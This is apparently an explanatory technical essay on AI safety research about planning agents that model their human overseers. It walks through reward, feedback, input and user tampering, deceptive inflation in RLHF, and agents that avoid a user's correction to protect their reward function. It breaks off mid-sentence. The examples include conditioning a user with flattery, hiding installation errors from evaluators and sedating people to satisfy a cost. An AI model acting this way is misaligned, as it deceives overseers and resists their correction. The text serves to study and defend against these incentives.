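# Planning agents whose world models include their human overseers, and the incentive to manipulate feedback

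## How a planner's predictions come to include the people who judge it

A planning agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by predicting their results. Many such agents have overseers, people who steer them by rating what they write, approving their next step, clicking on what they recommend or correcting their mistakes. Even an ordinary user who presses a "like" button is an overseer, and any signal an overseer sends is feedback. A planning agent can predict this feedback along with the other results of its actions. If it ranks its plans by the feedback it expects, it can rank a plan that changes the overseer above one that does the task. Research on AI safety treats this as a question about incentives, and takes most of its concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward.

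### World models, planners and rewards

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), which depends only on s and a. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. The agent seeks a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid world as its running example. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

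Outside toy grids, the agent rarely sees the whole state. A robot gets camera images and a recommender gets a log of clicks, and each has to infer the rest from the history of what it has observed and done. It also rarely knows T and has to learn it. A world model is the part of the agent that holds this knowledge. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that current research uses the phrase for many things, from video generators to learned simulators. The kind that matters here takes the history so far and a proposed action, and predicts what comes next.

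The planner uses those predictions to choose what to do. It draws up several candidate sequences of actions, runs each through the world model, scores the predicted futures and picks the sequence with the highest score. Usually the agent carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again, which limits the damage from wrong predictions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, calls this pattern "propose–simulate–score". It covers agents in which the world model describes in ordinary language what each action would change, and a separate function then scores the result.

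Some agents have no separate planner. Model-free reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error, making actions that led to reward more likely. Such an agent may never explicitly predict an overseer's reaction, but training still reinforces actions that raised the reward by influencing a person. The same incentives therefore matter for agents with or without a separate planner.

### How people get into the model

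The definition of an MDP does not separate people from the rest of the environment. For an agent that acts in the wider world, Everitt and colleagues suggest treating the physical state of the entire universe as the MDP's state. That state includes the overseer's opinions, mood and rating habits. A world model will predict ratings better if it captures something about the rater.

Some designers put people into the model on purpose. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a research programme from Meta, proposes giving agents a "mental world model" of the user's beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions, alongside a physical world model. The mental model's intended uses include predicting how a user will respond emotionally to a message and choosing conversational moves strategically to guide users towards their goals. A 2026 review, *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied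 AI*, treats inferring human intentions, beliefs and emotions as the central difficulty once robots have to deal with people. The purpose in both cases is to help people better. But a model that predicts which message will comfort a user can also predict which will earn a high rating, and the planner will choose whichever message its objective scores higher.

A world model can also come to include people without anyone planning it. Language models learn from text full of descriptions of what people do and how others react, and Zhu notes that predicting the next word of such text can teach a model implicit dynamics. More generally, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm for extracting that model from the agent's policy. The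 error of the extracted model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the goals require. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to those conditions and to somewhat less general agents.

These theorems concern whatever environment the agent's goals depend on. If reaching those goals depends on how people respond, the environment includes those people and the conclusion covers them. The theorems imply nothing about people for an agent that only plays chess against another program.

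### The feedback loop

Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe a loop in which an agent influences the person who gives it feedback. The agent acts, and the person observes the action or its result. The observation slightly changes the person's beliefs or mood, and the person then sends feedback, which the agent learns from or counts as its score. When the agent acts again, its previous action has already changed the person who will respond.

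The loop is hard to break because people have to observe behaviour before judging it, so any influence it has on them comes before the judgement. For example, people read a post before deciding whether to like it, and a post that stirs them up may get more likes for that reason alone. The incentive to manipulate feedback therefore exists even in a single-step interaction, though longer interactions strengthen it.

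An agent's data often doesn't show what changes in a person. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform and clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because he saw his friends in the cover photos. The platform's records for the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. Users' real interests are therefore a hidden variable that affects future clicks, and the articles they read can change those interests over time. A recommender can learn that some sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks later without explicitly representing those interests.

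### What a plan's score can measure

Even if a planner has a good world model that includes its overseer, its choice still depends on which number it assigns to each predicted future. The three candidates for that number are easy to confuse.

- The feedback the person will send. The planner predicts the ratings, approvals or clicks and adds them up.
- The predicted state of the world, judged by a fixed function. The count of diamonds minus rocks is a function of this sort. Nobody's opinion enters into it.
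- The person's present preferences. The planner predicts what will happen, including any change in the person, and asks how far the person as they are now would favour it.

A planner can earn high approval while serving the user's original preferences poorly. In an invented example, an assistant can help a user honestly and earn approval of 6 at every step. Or it can spend the first step conditioning the user, say by flattering them and encouraging them to distrust other sources. This annoys the user and earns only 2, but afterwards the user is easy to please and gives 9 at each later step. By the user's original preferences, those later steps are worth only 3 each.

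| Plan | Approval over two steps | Approval over three steps | Original preferences over three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Conditioning | 11 | 20 | 8 |

A planner that adds up predicted approval over two steps helps honestly, because honesty scores 12 and conditioning the overseer scores 11. Over three steps it chooses conditioning, which scores 20 against 18. Over n steps honesty scores 6n and conditioning scores 9n − 7, so conditioning's lead grows by 3 with each further step. Judged by the overseer's original preferences, conditioning is worth 3n − 1, which is below 6n for every n.

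The world model's predictions in this example are all correct, including that the user will approve. The problem comes from adding up that approval. A less accurate model that missed the change in the user, and so predicted 3 at each later step, would have led the planner to choose honest help. Improving an agent's predictions about people therefore does not, by itself, prevent manipulation.

Scoring the state of the world with a fixed function removes approval from the score, but someone has to write that function, and nobody knows how to write one for most of what people want from an assistant. The agent may also still gain by influencing people. If its score counts only the diamonds in a goal area, for example, it may gain by persuading someone to carry diamonds there. Scoring by the user's present preferences is closer to what the user would endorse in the example, but it requires an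 estimate of those preferences, which can become outdated because people's preferences also change without the agent's influence.

### Causal influence diagrams and the path test

This kind of arithmetic needs numbers that are usually unknown for real systems. A causal influence diagram lets us reason about incentives from structure alone. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) sets out the method for problems with a single decision. The diagram has a node for each decision the agent makes, each chance event and each utility (a quantity the agent tries to maximise). Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. The diagram cannot contain loops, so a process that unfolds over time needs new nodes for each step.

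Their example is a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat and whose utility is the person's fitness. Physical activity affects both fitness and the step count on a fitness tracker, but the system can see only the step count. In the diagram, arrows run from activity to step count, from step count to the recommendation (dotted), and from the recommendation to fitness. Information about activity is useful to the system, but the system can't change the activity, because no arrow runs from the recommendation back to it.

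An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when it can raise its score by way of its influence on that variable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this precise with a thought experiment. Take an optimal policy and leave its decision in place, with one exception: let the variable X have the value that some other decision d would have given it. If

E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

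then the decision affects the utility U through X. When this holds for every optimal policy, the incentive is present. For a news recommender the left-hand side is the number of clicks on its usual post from a user whose opinions a different post has shaped.

The same paper proves that a diagram with one decision D allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path D → … → X → … → U. If no path leads from D to X, the decision cannot affect X, and if no path leads from X to U, X cannot affect the utility. In either case the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, the proof constructs a set of numbers under which the incentive exists.

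In the recommender's diagram, the posts it shows influence the user's opinions, and those opinions influence clicks. The opinions lie on a path from decision to utility, so the system could have an incentive to shift them. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the system can have no incentive to change them because they were formed before the posts appeared. Everitt and colleagues then redesign the system so that its reward is the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, not actual clicks. The path disappears because shifting the real user's opinions no longer affects the reward. This works only if the click model describes the original user. If its training data already reflect what earlier posts did to people, the influence returns through the data. One way to avoid this is to train the model on posts that users saw individually.

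The test is useful mainly for ruling incentives out. An arrow from X to Y means that Y may depend on X, but the actual dependence can be zero. In the paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to assert that an agent lacks a given kind of instrumental goal. In the example of the invented assistant, suppose the conditioned user gives 5 at each later step instead of the original 9. The arrows stay the same, but conditioning now totals 12 over three steps, less than the 18 from honesty. Diagrams also cannot rank two incentives by strength, and they depend on the designer's causal assumptions. If the designer forgets that the assistant's tone affects the user's mood, the diagram will omit that path, and the test will miss any incentive that depends on it.

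### Influence, incentive and ability

Almost any system that talks to people influences them. A navigation app, for example, may gradually weaken its users' sense of direction. If the app's score does not depend on that sense of direction, the app has no incentive to weaken it, even if every optimal policy does so as a side effect. The path test will not detect this side effect, which may still be harmful.

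In the opposite case, a change would help the agent, but the agent cannot bring it about. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would benefit if its opponent resigned on the next move but usually has no way to make that happen. Earlier definitions counted this as an incentive, and the requirement that the path start at the agent's own decision is meant to exclude it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which builds a formal account of intention on similar models, describes a recommender whose best outcome would be for the user to fall asleep. Under that account, the recommender does not intend this outcome because it cannot cause it.

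Even if an agent's decisions can affect its score through the user, and some plan would raise the score that way, the agent may never find that plan. Kasirzadeh and Evans define the opportunity and its use separately. Manipulation is "learnable" for a recommender if influencing the user would raise its expected reward. The recommender "exploits" it only if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations didn't change preferences. The second definition is about behaviour, and checking it takes an experiment.

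The evidence on how well current systems can predict other people is mixed. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models as world models on records of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write secret orders, and on trades from the betting market Polymarket. A Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned on these records predicted the entire next Diplomacy board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when given one player's. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, which was not fine-tuned, fell from 40.5% to 7.5%. The loss was much smaller on Polymarket, where Qwen3-8B predicted the direction of the price correctly 65.5% of the time with everyone's orders and 60.2% with only the agent's. Adding the other traders' orders barely helped a smaller Qwen model when the agent's own large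 order was driving the price.

An overseer who reads and rates an answer is probably more like that last case than like a Diplomacy rival, because the overseer is responding to the agent. This is an extrapolation, since neither dataset includes anyone whose job is to judge the agent. Ni and colleagues also found that the models overestimated how often their plans would succeed. A planner with this weakness might well try to manipulate someone and fail, which is still a risk, though a different one from competent manipulation.

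### Kinds of tampering

Four terms describe what an agent does when it acts on such an incentive.

- Reward tampering is changing the process that produces reward instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.
- Feedback tampering is influencing the people or data from which the agent's reward function is trained or updated. A hypothetical agent that receives updates from its manufacturer might forge one that makes every outcome count as a success.
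- Input tampering is changing what the evaluator sees, so that its judgement no longer tracks the real state of the world. A self-driving car that exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived would be doing this.
- User tampering is changing a user's preferences or opinions because the changed user will yield more reward later. The assistant in the invented example does this when it plans three steps ahead.

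Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering in recommenders is distinct from reward tampering, even though the user's reaction determines the reward. The reward function in a recommender is a fixed rule that turns clicks into numbers, and the agent doesn't change it. The agent changes the user, who is part of the environment, and so alters the transition function T. Guarding the code that computes the reward doesn't prevent this. When the same user's ratings also train the reward function, as they do for many language models, conditioning the user also corrupts the training data, so a single act is both user tampering and feedback tampering.

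## Formal analysis: tampering with reward, and scoring plans by the present objective

Early formal work on tampering did not include overseers. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied an idealised agent that can falsify its own observations. Their argument explains why an agent scored by a signal has reason to take control of it. Later researchers proposed scoring plans by something the agent cannot control, which is difficult to find when the overseers are human.

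### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's agent always computes the best action given its beliefs. No real computer can do this, but assuming it ensures that the agent's choices depend on its objective and not on a lack of skill. A "delusion box" between the agent and its environment can rewrite whatever the agent observes. Each action consists of an ordinary action in the environment and a small program for the box to run. The box starts with a program that changes nothing.

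A reward-maximising agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It does not know at first whether the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is then worth at least p per step. Refraining is worth at most

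p · r̄ + (1 − p) · 1,

even on the generous assumption that the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If ordinary work earns 0.5 per step, the threshold is 2/3, and if it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. Doing well at the task postpones the switch but doesn't prevent it, because the agent can explore until it is nearly certain that the box is there.

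Other objectives mostly lead to the same result. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain outcome fakes the observation when that is quicker than bringing the outcome about. An agent that scores points for correct predictions feeds itself an easily predicted signal. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. It has no lasting use for the box because it learns nothing about the world from a signal it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue most of this informally, without complete proofs.

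The reward-maximising agent only has to falsify the reward. It can leave its other observations intact and use them to act in the world. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because its reward is already at the maximum and it can lose that reward only if something changes its code. An overseer who wants to repair such an agent would threaten its reward.

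### Scoring something other than the signal

Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that reinforcement learning in the real world only produces agents that maximise expected reward, which is not what people want from them. Dewey instead proposed "value learners", which maximise a utility function they do not know at first. The designers specify what counts as evidence about that function. The agent applies its current estimate of the function to the whole predicted history, including its own actions. A history in which it switches on a delusion box and then sees diamonds need not score well, because the history includes the act of switching on the box.

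Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that a reward-maximising agent works against every attempt to stop it tampering, and that this problem disappears for an agent of Dewey's kind. But they add that such an agent could still have a reason to drug people if that made its job easier, so protecting the agent's utility function does not protect the people whose wishes the function is about.

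*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model's state. In one of the paper's two examples, a variable in the environment keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the variable's next value. If it watches the variable, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. It can also overwrite its own view of the variable, as with a delusion box, but then it can only guess at random, and its average falls to 0.5. Because its model predicts this loss, the agent does not overwrite its view.

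Hibbard's other example gives the same result for a variable the agent never observes directly and has to infer. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove a general theorem. The deterrent also disappears in a fully predictable environment, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs its observations and loses nothing by falsifying them. In addition, the designer has to describe what matters before knowing what the learned model will look like. A utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent finds something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and to his health. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes having to write the whole utility function by hand as the main drawback of agents of this type.

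The deterrent in Hibbard's examples works because the agent uses its observations both to choose actions and to estimate its score, so falsifying them makes it worse at its task. A human overseer, however, observes the world through different sensors from the agent's, so the agent can blind the overseer without losing the observations it needs to act.

### A reward function that the agent can change

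Everitt and colleagues, who introduced the grid of rocks and diamonds in their work on reward tampering, treat tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input as separate problems. To study changes to the function, they extend the ordinary decision process with a variable θₜ that represents the reward function in force at time t. The agent receives R(Sₜ; θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world. Both the agent's actions and the user's corrections can change θ from one step to the next. The causal influence diagram then has a path from the agent's action, through the next reward function, to the reward, so the agent may have an incentive to change the function.

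In the grid version, θ consists of two numbers:

reward = θ_diamond · (diamonds in goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in goal area).

The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings wrongly give +1 for each rock and no positive reward for a diamond. If the agent walks over the tile where the user stands, the user corrects the settings to −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. Two other tiles are switches that each flip one of these numbers between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them.

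The following table gives the reward per step once everything is in place. It assumes an invented stock of two rocks and one diamond, with the initial value of a diamond set at −1, and ignores walking time.

| Plan | Reward received | Judged by the initial function | Judged by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user, bring the rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Visit the user, bring the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
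| Flip the diamond switch, bring everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

A standard agent picks the plan under which it receives the most reward. It flips the diamond switch so that both numbers are +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds. This is also the optimal policy in Everitt and colleagues' example. The agent maximizes neither the reward function it started with nor the one its designers intended.

The mathematics alone does not identify this plan as tampering. Without the labels, the grid is an ordinary decision process in which stepping on certain tiles changes later rewards, and the agent solves it correctly. The plan counts as tampering because the designers intended the reward function to match their wishes only if the agent stayed off the switches and did not walk around the user. Everitt and colleagues include such conditions in their definition of tampering, so identifying it requires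 knowing what the designers assumed.

### Scoring by the present objective

Jürgen Schmidhuber met the same problem in 2007 while designing Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. Everitt and colleagues credit him with what may be the first solution, which is to judge predicted futures by the reward function held now. A standard agent at time k picks the plan that maximises

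R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; θₘ),

where m is the last step. An agent with present-objective scoring maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; θₖ).

Only the subscripts of θ differ. The function θₖ was in place before the agent chose its action, so no plan can change it. Flipping the diamond switch no longer raises the score for bringing the diamond, because the agent evaluates the resulting pile with θₖ, which penalises diamonds.

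However, the agent repeats this calculation at every step, using whatever function it has at that point. If the function changes, so do the agent's plans, and it may carry rocks into the goal area only to remove them later to make room for diamonds. A planner can treat the prospect of such a change in two ways, which lead to opposite behaviour towards the user.

The foreseeing version, called "TI-considering" (TI for time inconsistency), predicts that it will act on a different function after a change. In the grid, it predicts that visiting the user will make it gather diamonds. That future is worth −1 by its present function, while gathering rocks is worth 2, so it walks around the user. It also stays off the switches, because flipping the diamond switch would lead it to add a diamond to the pile and reduce the total to 1. The foreseeing agent protects its reward function from everyone,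 including the person trying to correct it. Stephen Omohundro predicted such behaviour for AI systems in general in 2008. Hibbard proves that an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict gain never changes its utility function, provided that it discounts future utility at a constant rate and that the environment can neither read nor alter its program.

The "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it will keep following its present reward function, even if that function is changed. Visiting the user therefore lowers a plan's score only by the steps it takes. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, a wall blocks the direct route to the rocks and diamonds, and the user stands on the shortest open path. The agent sets out to fetch rocks and takes that path, walking over the user. The user corrects the reward function, and from the next step the agent plans to gather diamonds, as its designers wanted.

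The good result depends on where the user stands. If the user were in a far corner, the same agent would take the rocks and never receive the correction, because its objective gives it no reason to seek one. Likewise, if a switch lay on its shortest route, the agent would step on the switch and accidentally corrupt its own function. Everitt and colleagues describe the choice between the versions as one between protecting the function from accidents and letting the user change it. Giving the agent a reason to seek correction requires a different objective, such as learning the intended function directly or using the function that feedback would have produced under a harmless policy.

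SARSA evaluates actions by assuming that the agent will keep following its actual policy, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of it may be naturally foreseeing. Q-learning evaluates actions by assuming that the best available action will follow, and may be naturally ignoring. A designer who never considers whether an agent should be foreseeing or ignoring may therefore make that decision simply by choosing an algorithm.

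For agents that learn from people, the ignoring version removes the incentive for feedback tampering without preventing updates to the reward function. Suppose that a program trained on people's ratings computes the reward, and that new ratings update the program every night. A standard agent may gain by influencing tonight's ratings, because tomorrow's program will score it. An ignoring agent scores its entire plan with today's program, so tonight's ratings don't affect its choice. The incentive is guaranteed to disappear only under certain assumptions about how the reward function relates to the rest of the world.

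### Three assumptions and how an overseer can break them

Everitt and colleagues state three assumptions, all of which must hold for the foreseeing version to have no incentive regarding the reward function beyond preserving it. The ignoring version has no incentive to influence the reward function at all, as long as that function is private and state-based.

**The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's own actions, so the diagram has no arrow from θ to a later state. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its function to convince others that it will cooperate. A human overseer who reads the function and acts on its contents can create the same incentive. For example, a purchasing assistant's present function might count completed orders, while its manager regularly inspects the function and releases a larger budget only if the function penalises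 overspending. The assistant can complete three orders with the small budget and ten with the large one. Even the ignoring version then has a reason to write a penalty into its function, because it predicts that this will lead to ten orders and judges them by its present function, which contains no penalty.

Privacy fails more thoroughly if the "reward function" is the overseer's judgement. People's opinions guide how they rate an agent, and also what they buy, whom they trust and what they tell their colleagues, so changing those opinions changes the world directly.

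**The reward function is uninformative about the world.** Under this assumption, knowing the function's current settings does not help predict what will happen next. In practice, people often revise their instructions because of something they know. For example, the owner of a gardening robot might read the weather forecast and raise the weight on tender plants when frost is coming. The robot could then infer the frost from the new weight. A foreseeing robot may therefore have a reason to provoke a revision, perhaps by neglecting a tender plant to see how strongly the owner reacts. The ignoring version has no such reason because it plans as if it would never see the later settings.

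**The reward function is state-based.** The present function scores a future moment by the state of the world at that moment, not by the reward function in force then. An objective such as "one point for every week in which the overseer is content by the standards they hold that week" breaks this assumption. Present-objective scoring keeps that rule fixed, but the rule refers to standards that the agent can change. Similarly, if the present function of the invented assistant from the first section adds up future approval, the assistant still conditions the user when it plans three steps ahead, even though the function never changes.

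A designer could satisfy the last assumption by counting the overseer's standards as part of the state of the world. The reward function would then be formally state-based, but the incentive would return because the agent could raise its reward by changing the overseer's mind. For this reason the result may not carry over to recommenders, whose fixed reward rule counts the clicks of people the system can change. Present-objective scoring protects a criterion that already exists outside the overseer's future reactions, but it does not help designers write one.

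### Tampering with the input

Schmidhuber's remedy also does not solve the delusion box problem. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would still use the box, because it can falsify the inputs to its reward function without changing the function. Everitt and colleagues model this with an evaluator that receives an observation O(S; θᴼ) instead of the state S, where θᴼ describes how the state turns into an observation. Some changes in θᴼ are harmless, such as a robot turning its head. Input tampering is a change in θᴼ beyond the range the designers intended.

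In the grid for this problem, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond that stays in view as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. Adding a fifth fake clears the view. A standard agent gets the most reward by adding four fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area.

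One remedy is to let the reward depend on the entire history of actions and observations. The history shows whether the agent visited the tile that makes fakes, so the reward function can disregard the agent's later observations if it did. Everitt and colleagues argue that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. The function gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the grid, it would reward the agent only for taking one step up, walking right and then stopping. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who can write such a function could program the policy directly. A useful version would have to recognise from the history whether the task was done, while leaving the agent free to find a better way of doing it.

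The other remedy, which develops Hibbard's proposal, computes reward from the agent's beliefs about the state of the world instead of from the raw observation. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens knows that the diamond is fake, so its belief about the goal area does not change and neither does its reward.

This moves the difficulty to reading the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), but after further training represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old code would then encourage the opposite behaviour. Under present-objective scoring, a foreseeing agent may resist changes to its predictive model to keep its later behaviour in line with its present goal. An ignoring agent has no such incentive, but it can still gain by forming beliefs that the reward function misreads. The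 agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done, or its beliefs will contain nothing for the function to read.

Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with the ignoring version of present-objective scoring. Under their assumptions, the resulting agent has no incentive to tamper with either its reward function or its inputs. The result is theoretical, and they left practical algorithms and tests to later work. It also doesn't establish that the reward function is a good one, and an agent can exploit a badly written function without tampering with anything.

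### When the sensor is a person

Belief-based rewards still need a written definition of success. Developers of language models usually lack one, so they have people evaluate outputs instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the evaluators see only part of what the model did. Its running example is an assistant that installs software by executing commands and can send error messages where the user never sees them.

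They let the assistant observe the full state while the evaluator sees only an observation o. From o, the evaluator forms a belief B about what really happened and works out the average value G of the possibilities. The probability of preferring o to o′ is

σ(β · (E_B[G | o] − E_B[G | o′])),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the option that looks better. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if they were about what really happened. If each course of events always produces the same observation, then unlimited comparisons teach the reward model a function G_obs, up to a constant. For any course of events, G_obs is the value that the evaluator would infer from its appearance.

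To illustrate the effect of this error, suppose a failed installation is worth −10 and an untouched system 0. If the log shows an error, the evaluator recognises the failure and values it at −10. If the log is clean, the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant changed nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so it assigns an average value of −2. A failure with the error hidden therefore earns 8 points more than the same failure with the error showing. At β = 0.5, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure about 98% of the time, so training reinforces hiding errors.

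A more suspicious evaluator might assume that every clean log hides a failure and value it at −10. The assistant then gains nothing by hiding errors, but it also gets −10 when it sensibly leaves the system alone, so it has an incentive to spend effort proving that nothing went wrong. Lang and colleagues describe a related case in which the assistant fills the output with excessively detailed logs.

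Lang and colleagues define the two failures in terms of two errors. The overestimation error of a course of events is the amount by which G_obs exceeds its real value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G_obs falls short of it. In the example with the trusting evaluator, the hidden failure has an overestimation error of 8 and the untouched system has an underestimation error of 2. "Deceptive inflation" means increasing overestimation to look better than the truth. "Overjustification" means giving up real value to correct an underestimate. Lang and colleagues prove that when observations are deterministic and the policy favoured by RLHF is worse than the best policy, the favoured policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best one.

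Scoring plans by the present objective doesn't fix this, because a frozen reward model preserves the evaluator's mistakes. Hibbard's deterrent is also missing, since the assistant keeps its full view of the system when it hides an error from the user. Lang and colleagues examine one remedy, which is to model the evaluator's limited view when interpreting the feedback. If the designers know B, the evaluator's choices sometimes determine the true values up to a constant. In other cases, the remaining ambiguity can be large enough to permit arbitrarily bad policies. In proof-of-concept experiments, they found that this modelling can improve performance. They also describe an unrealistic ideal in which the evaluator knows the assistant's exact policy and reasons perfectly about the environment. The assistant then gains nothing by merely appearing to do well, because the evaluator's feedback is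 correct on average even when the evaluator observes nothing.

Real evaluators are probably worse than the modeled one. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator chooses in proportion to the value it expects, which they call optimistic. They also assume that the observation depends on the environment and not directly on the agent's actions, which excludes an asset manager that falsely assures its client that the investments are growing. Finally, they assume that the evaluator has no changing internal state, which excludes any lasting change in the evaluator. For example, an assistant that could make its user more trusting would raise the value of every clean log that followed.

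### A fixed cost that reads people's states

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) is a prominent proposal for combining a planner and a world model with a fixed objective, a cost that a separate module computes. The cost module has two parts, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The "intrinsic cost" is hard-wired and computes the agent's immediate discomfort, for instance from damage to itself or breaking a built-in constraint on its behaviour. The "critic" is trainable and predicts the intrinsic cost of future states.

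LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, to prevent uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. Designers could build social drives into it, so that the agent finds it pleasant when people nearby are happy, unpleasant when they are in pain and rewarding when they praise it. A separate module, the configurator, can adjust the intrinsic cost to suit the task. On this basis, LeCun argues that such agents could be capable while remaining controllable and empathetic. He offered the design as a vision for research, so a short treatment of any one module is to be expected.

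Immutability has the same effect as present-objective scoring. If no plan can change the cost function, the agent gains nothing by trying, and reward tampering in the narrow sense disappears. However, an immutable cost cannot be corrected if it turns out to be wrong. And if the configurator can adjust the cost while the agent is running, a planner that predicts those adjustments has the same incentive to influence them as the foreseeing agent does.

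A cost computed from people's states raises a further problem, because the agent's actions affect those states. LeCun did not specify how to compute such a cost, so any detailed criticism has to start from a guess. One natural method would be to have raters score video frames from 1 to 10 on whether nearby people are happy, are praising the robot or are in pain. The designers could then train a neural network to reproduce the scores and freeze it inside the cost module.

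A planner with a good model of people could satisfy this cost by confining them to bed on a permanent opiate drip. They would be in no pain and, in their delirium, might thank the robot for keeping the drip running. The frozen network would give excellent scores. This would be user tampering, because the robot's action would affect the cost by changing the people's condition. It would not be reward tampering, since the robot would not have touched its cost function, or input tampering, since its cameras would show what was really happening.

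Input tampering is possible too. The same robot might find that watching films of happy people lowers its cost, and then that certain odd textures in the picture lower it further. Both the frozen network and the trainable critic will make mistakes on situations unlike their training data. A planner that searches a large space of actions for the lowest predicted cost will tend to find the plans for which those mistakes lower the prediction most. A hard-wired rule against restraining people would exclude the opiate plan, but the planner would then choose the next-best plan that the rule does not cover.

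A good social cost may still be possible. Most people care about others to some degree, so some mechanism in the brain produces that concern, and an artificial version might work too. The objection is that nobody knows how to specify one, and that a few plausible ingredients are not enough for a planner that can find their flaws.

Defenders of the architecture can reply that safety need not depend on the cost alone. An "altruism controller" could track how much of a plan's appeal comes from social drives and how much from instrumental ones, such as gaining resources. An unusual balance or an unfamiliar situation would trigger reconsideration of the plan at a higher level. Other parts of the critic could check plans against ethics, psychology and the standards of good reasoning. This would not be provably safe, and the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it, but RLHF and most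 other current approaches are not provably safe either.

The comparison with RLHF is fair, and a monitor might well catch some bad plans. It is less clear that this one would catch the opiate plan, because almost all of that plan's appeal comes from the social drives, and the controller is meant to favour plans with that balance. The additional checks might do better, but someone would have to write code that recognises an ethical plan, which is at least as hard as writing a cost function that recognises a happy person.

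## Formal analysis: learning from feedback the agent cannot steer

If nobody can write down a reward function for what people want, an agent has to learn one from them. An agent that learns while it acts can influence what it learns, and it may score better by learning a reward function that is easy to satisfy. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out which learning processes prevent this.

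### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

In the formal model, the agent has a single life of fixed length. A complete history h lists everything the agent does and observes. At the end of that history, the learning process ρ assigns each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ). The agent does not know which environment μ it is in, so it starts with a prior ξ over environments. It then chooses the policy π with the highest expected score, where a history's score is the average of its rewards under each R, weighted by P(R | h, ρ).

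A learning process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule η ties reward functions to environments, so that

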